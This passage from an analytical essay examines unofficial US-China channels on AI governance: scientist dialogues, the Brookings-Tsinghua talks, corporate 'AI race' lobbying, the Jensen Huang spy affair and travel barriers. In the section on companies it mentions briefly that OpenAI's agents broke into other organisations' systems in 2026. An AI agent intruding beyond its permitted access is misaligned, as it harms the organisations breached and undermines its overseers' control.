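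The series has had good access to officials in China. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The Financial Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, took the officials' presence as a sign of tacit endorsement. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks, signed the Shanghai statement. He also met Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, a member of the 24-person Politburo, that month, according to the *Special Edition* from Concordia AI, whose chief executive also signed the statement.

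The dialogues' clearest link to policy is through the people who took part. Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who also signed the Shanghai statement, belong to the leadership of the China AI Safety and Development Association, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). A Chinese planning commission official has confirmed that institutions founded the association with government support, so ideas from the dialogues have a route into official discussions. China's revised safety framework, published two months after the Shanghai meeting, warned about loss of control. But Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, was giving a similar warning that summer, and no public evidence shows who persuaded whom.

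The scientists' effect on Washington is harder to find. The London declaration warned that people with little technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Trump and Xi took up AI the following month, but the Mythos model had already alarmed both governments. Beijing can treat Yao as one of its own advisers, while Bengio and Hinton work in Canada and ask for international controls that the Trump administration opposes.

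### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Think tanks have tried to influence officials more directly. In July 2019, at a forum at Tsinghua, the Brookings Institution proposed talks on AI and national security to Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The first round took place that October. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) counts 11 rounds by January 2025, held in third countries or, during the pandemic, by video. Colin Kahl, who had run defence policy at the Pentagon under Biden, led the American team. Two private foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, paid for the talks.

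Much of the work concerned vocabulary. By early 2024 the Chinese team had proposed 64 terms for a shared glossary and the Americans 42, and they had agreed on how to interpret 25. For the first six, including "autonomous weapons systems", they compared their governments' official definitions instead of inventing a compromise. The definitions matter because two governments that promise human "control" over a weapon need to know whether they mean the same thing.

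Brookings claims that its dialogue influenced the official talks of 2024. Shortly before the Geneva meeting, its *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explained that the teams had worked discreetly partly to give their governments the confidence to deal with each other directly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, also say the dialogue helped prepare for Geneva. Kahl links the dialogue to Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons in Lima that November as well.

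The claim about Geneva is weak. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre and took part in the dialogue, called the official meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), saying that it lacked diplomatic preparation and that the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Nine rounds of private talks had therefore not given the officials a common agenda, though they may have helped get the meeting scheduled. An anonymous participant in another unofficial series, which had taken up AI around 2018, told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the presidents' list in 2023 without such talks, but this participant was judging their own work.

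The nuclear claim is more plausible. By April 2024 the two teams had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. But according to The Washington Times (2024), Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation at the Geneva talks in May, said afterwards that Beijing had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces at those talks. Xi accepted the principle of human control six months later. The Chinese experts' agreement did not reliably indicate their government's position in May, though the Americans may have learned from it how that position could change.

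Human control was already American policy, so any influence the dialogue had on this point must have been in Beijing, where the records are closed. Xiao Qian, who helped start the talks on the Chinese side, has said that geopolitical tension limited their progress. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, by Xiao and Zhu, describes the talks as progressing "haltingly" from 2019 to 2024.

Unofficial talks have also produced ideas that diplomats could use now. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a role-play from the other series, in which one invented country's AI weapon mistakenly kills another country's pilot. Participants soon saw that nobody would believe the killing was an accident unless the army had documented its safety work beforehand. They began drafting standards for investigating such accidents and for keeping the weapon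 out of service until its owner had fixed the fault. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 will need similar rules for either side to believe the other's account of an AI accident.

### Whether Chinese experts speak for themselves

A common objection to these meetings is that the Chinese participants are not independent of the state. Tsinghua CISS's own list of its team, in *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), supports this. It includes two retired senior colonels and a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that Western analysts link to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. A few "important team members" preferred to remain anonymous.

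Some American participants consider these links useful. A former senior official told DefenseScoop that someone at every meeting probably has the job of collecting information on the Americans. "We actually want to impart information," the official said, adding that a report sent through Chinese intelligence would get back to China faster. Soviet scientists at Pugwash also needed their government's permission to travel, and a 1961 staff report for a US Senate subcommittee attacked the conferences as a vehicle for Soviet propaganda. The scientists' official ties worried the senators, but they also helped the arguments about missile defence reach Moscow.

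This answers the objection when brokers carry messages, but not when they certify facts. If a Chinese professor with official approval says that a laboratory has stopped a dangerous training run, American officials have little more reason to believe it than if a diplomat had said it. Close supervision also discourages participants from admitting that their own government might be wrong.

The Americans have official ties as well, though many are to people who have left office. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, took part in the Thailand talks, and his team met Pentagon officials beforehand. But most of Kahl's former colleagues lost power when Trump returned. A Chinese team that reports to its current government may therefore be talking to Americans who are closer to the previous US administration. David Edelman of MIT, another participant in the Brookings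 talks, sees an advantage in this distance from government, because officials can deny any connection with an idea they dislike. The drawback is that they can also ignore good ideas.

### Companies and the story of an AI race

AI companies have information that scientists and governments lack. When OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, only OpenAI had the records to establish that the agents were its own. Edelman points out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is largely a private invention, so talks that exclude companies leave out the people who build it. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva twice in 2023.

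The case against companies as brokers is that some of them helped create the hostility they would be asked to reduce. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim make this argument in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026). Liu's companion article in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, traces the story of a race with China through advertisements, white papers, congressional testimony, lobbying documents and press reports.

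| Year | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Told US intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions to keep pace |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Told senators that restricting innovation would mean falling behind Chinese competitors |
| 2021 | A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt | Called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter chip controls |
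| 2024 | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Funded a website warning that a California safety bill would help China |
| 2025 | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI | Bought a full-page advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War" |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI plan |

One official later concluded that Altman's warning was only a sales pitch. Liu contrasts such claims with China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy, which mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. A state project to build AGI would require concentrating the country's compute in one place, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to do this. Rendall and colleagues compare the lobbying to earlier cases in which groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from confrontation exaggerated foreign threats.

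The evidence shows that companies used the story, but the claim that they created it is less convincing. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American defence officials had their own reasons to pay attention to this. Liu traces the 2022 chip controls to officials and researchers who feared that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance. Politicians in both parties have adopted the language. Lawfare quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer on the danger of falling behind.

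American companies also disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic wants to withhold chips from China and Nvidia wants to sell them there, and each says its policy would help America win. A threat can be real even if the people warning of it have a motive to exaggerate, as Liu partly concedes when she allows that some of the story's promoters are sincere.

The evidence about China also has gaps. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Liu notes that Chinese companies invest far less than American ones, but this could reflect a shortage of money and chips more than a lack of ambition. Public plans also would not reveal a secret programme. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The article names it among the groups that shaped Biden's policy. Hashim, one of the paper's four authors, is Transformer's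 editor.

Talk of a race still makes it harder for companies to act as brokers. Shortly after Trump's AI plan came out in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that the plan's opening claim of a race for "global dominance" made it very hard to argue for safeguards in China. But Schmidt's example suggests that people who promote the race can still engage with China. Four years after his commission's warning, he proposed red lines and staff exchanges in Shanghai, and he joined Hinton in the meeting with Chen Jining.

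### The case of Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang had perhaps better access to both governments than any other executive. After Trump fell out with Elon Musk in 2025, the analyst Lizzi Lee described Huang as Beijing's favourite link to America, according to Dagens Næringsliv's *Nvidia-sjefen erstatter Musk som Kinas brobygger til USA*. She said that Chinese leaders see business people as a counterweight to hawks in Washington. In July 2025, days after meeting Trump, Huang made his third visit of the year to Beijing. He travelled with Trump to the Beijing summit in May 2026.

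Huang had more success in Washington than in Beijing. He argued that Chinese developers should depend on American chips, and persuaded Trump to allow sales of the H20 and later the H200. But weeks after he met senior officials in Beijing in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20's security, as Bloomberg's *China summons Nvidia over H20 chip security after US trade deal talks* reports. In August 2026 Nvidia told regulators that it had sold China only a small number of H200s because Beijing restricted purchases, according to Gândul's *Cea mai valoroasă companie de cipuri din lume, Nvidia*. There is no public evidence that Huang carried messages about AI safety between the two governments.

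On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a Chinese spy operation had targeted him. The report centred on Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed. She is not related to him. He resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks later. The public claims are based on very different evidence.

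| Claim | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Jensen Huang had an affair with a business executive | He admitted it in an open letter, without naming her |
| Alice Huang worked for China's Ministry of State Security | Unnamed American sources say so, but China denies it and nobody has proved it publicly |
| Jensen Huang knowingly helped a spy | No public evidence; he told Trump he knew nothing of any spying |
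| Nvidia's secrets reached Beijing | Nvidia's board said in November that it had no reason to believe so, but its inquiry continues |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | American officials have investigated, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |

China's foreign ministry called the first report "groundless speculation" on 30 October, according to Yeni Şafak's *China slams 'groundless' report of spying on Nvidia's Jensen Huang*. On 9 November its spokesman called the spying claims "nothing but smears", as Outlook India's *China Rejects Jensen Huang ‘Chinese Spy’ Allegations, Calls Claims A Smear* reports. American officials differed over the strength of the evidence that Beijing had recruited Alice Huang, and the Justice Department had reached no conclusion by 12 November, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang*. Trump later said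 the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang, according to Western Standard's *Nvidia unanimously brings back Jensen Huang as CEO*.

The suspicion alone forced out the best-connected commercial go-between. Anyone with access to both governments is an attractive target for spies, and executives are more exposed than diplomats, who normally have to report foreign contacts to security officers. When the story broke, Nvidia's spokesman defended the meetings with Alice Huang as routine, saying the chief executive talks to thousands of customers' executives a year. Someone with that many contacts cannot easily vet them all.

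Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's CEO may have made it less clear whom he speaks for. Nvidia's board took advice from senior American officials before reinstating him, according to Mint's *Nvidia brings back Jensen Huang as CEO amid China ‘spy’ affair row*, and Trump publicly welcomed the decision. Chinese officials now have more reason to see him as a representative of the US government, while supporters of chip controls in Congress already distrust his interest in selling to China.

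The official talks on AI did not depend on Huang. Trump and Xi discussed AI at the Shenzhen summit a week after Huang resigned. Dylan Loh, a political scientist in Singapore quoted by The Straits Times, had correctly expected that the scandal would not dominate the summit.

### Visas, travel warnings and security inquiries

Scientists and executives can act as go-betweens only if they can travel, and both governments have made travel harder. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story early that year, reported that Chinese officials feared travellers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain them as bargaining chips.

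A 2020 US order bars many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students in critical fields, though Trump soon said that Chinese students were welcome. Sudden changes like these make planning a visit risky for a young researcher, even if officials eventually grant the visa.

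Americans face risks in China as well. In 2025 Chinese authorities stopped a Wells Fargo banker and an employee of the US Commerce Department from leaving the country. On 30 November 2026 the United States warned about China's new decrees, which gave companies another reason not to send staff there.

Security inquiries also deter people who have done nothing wrong. Under the China Initiative, American prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, in January 2021 with hiding ties to China, and dropped the case a year later. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States after such cases, and 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. Many of these scientists speak both languages and know colleagues in both countries, which would make them good go-betweens.

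American politicians can face criticism for such contacts too. In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

Organisers have responded by holding meetings in places such as Munich, Venice, London and Thailand. This avoids the need for American or Chinese visas, but Chinese experts may still need permission to leave China, and those who get it are likely to be senior people whom the authorities trust. They are well placed to carry a message to Beijing, but younger engineers who work on the models every day may know more about how the models fail. Washington and Beijing could make it easier for these engineers to attend by issuing short-term visas for named meetings and promising not to detain participants or search their devices.
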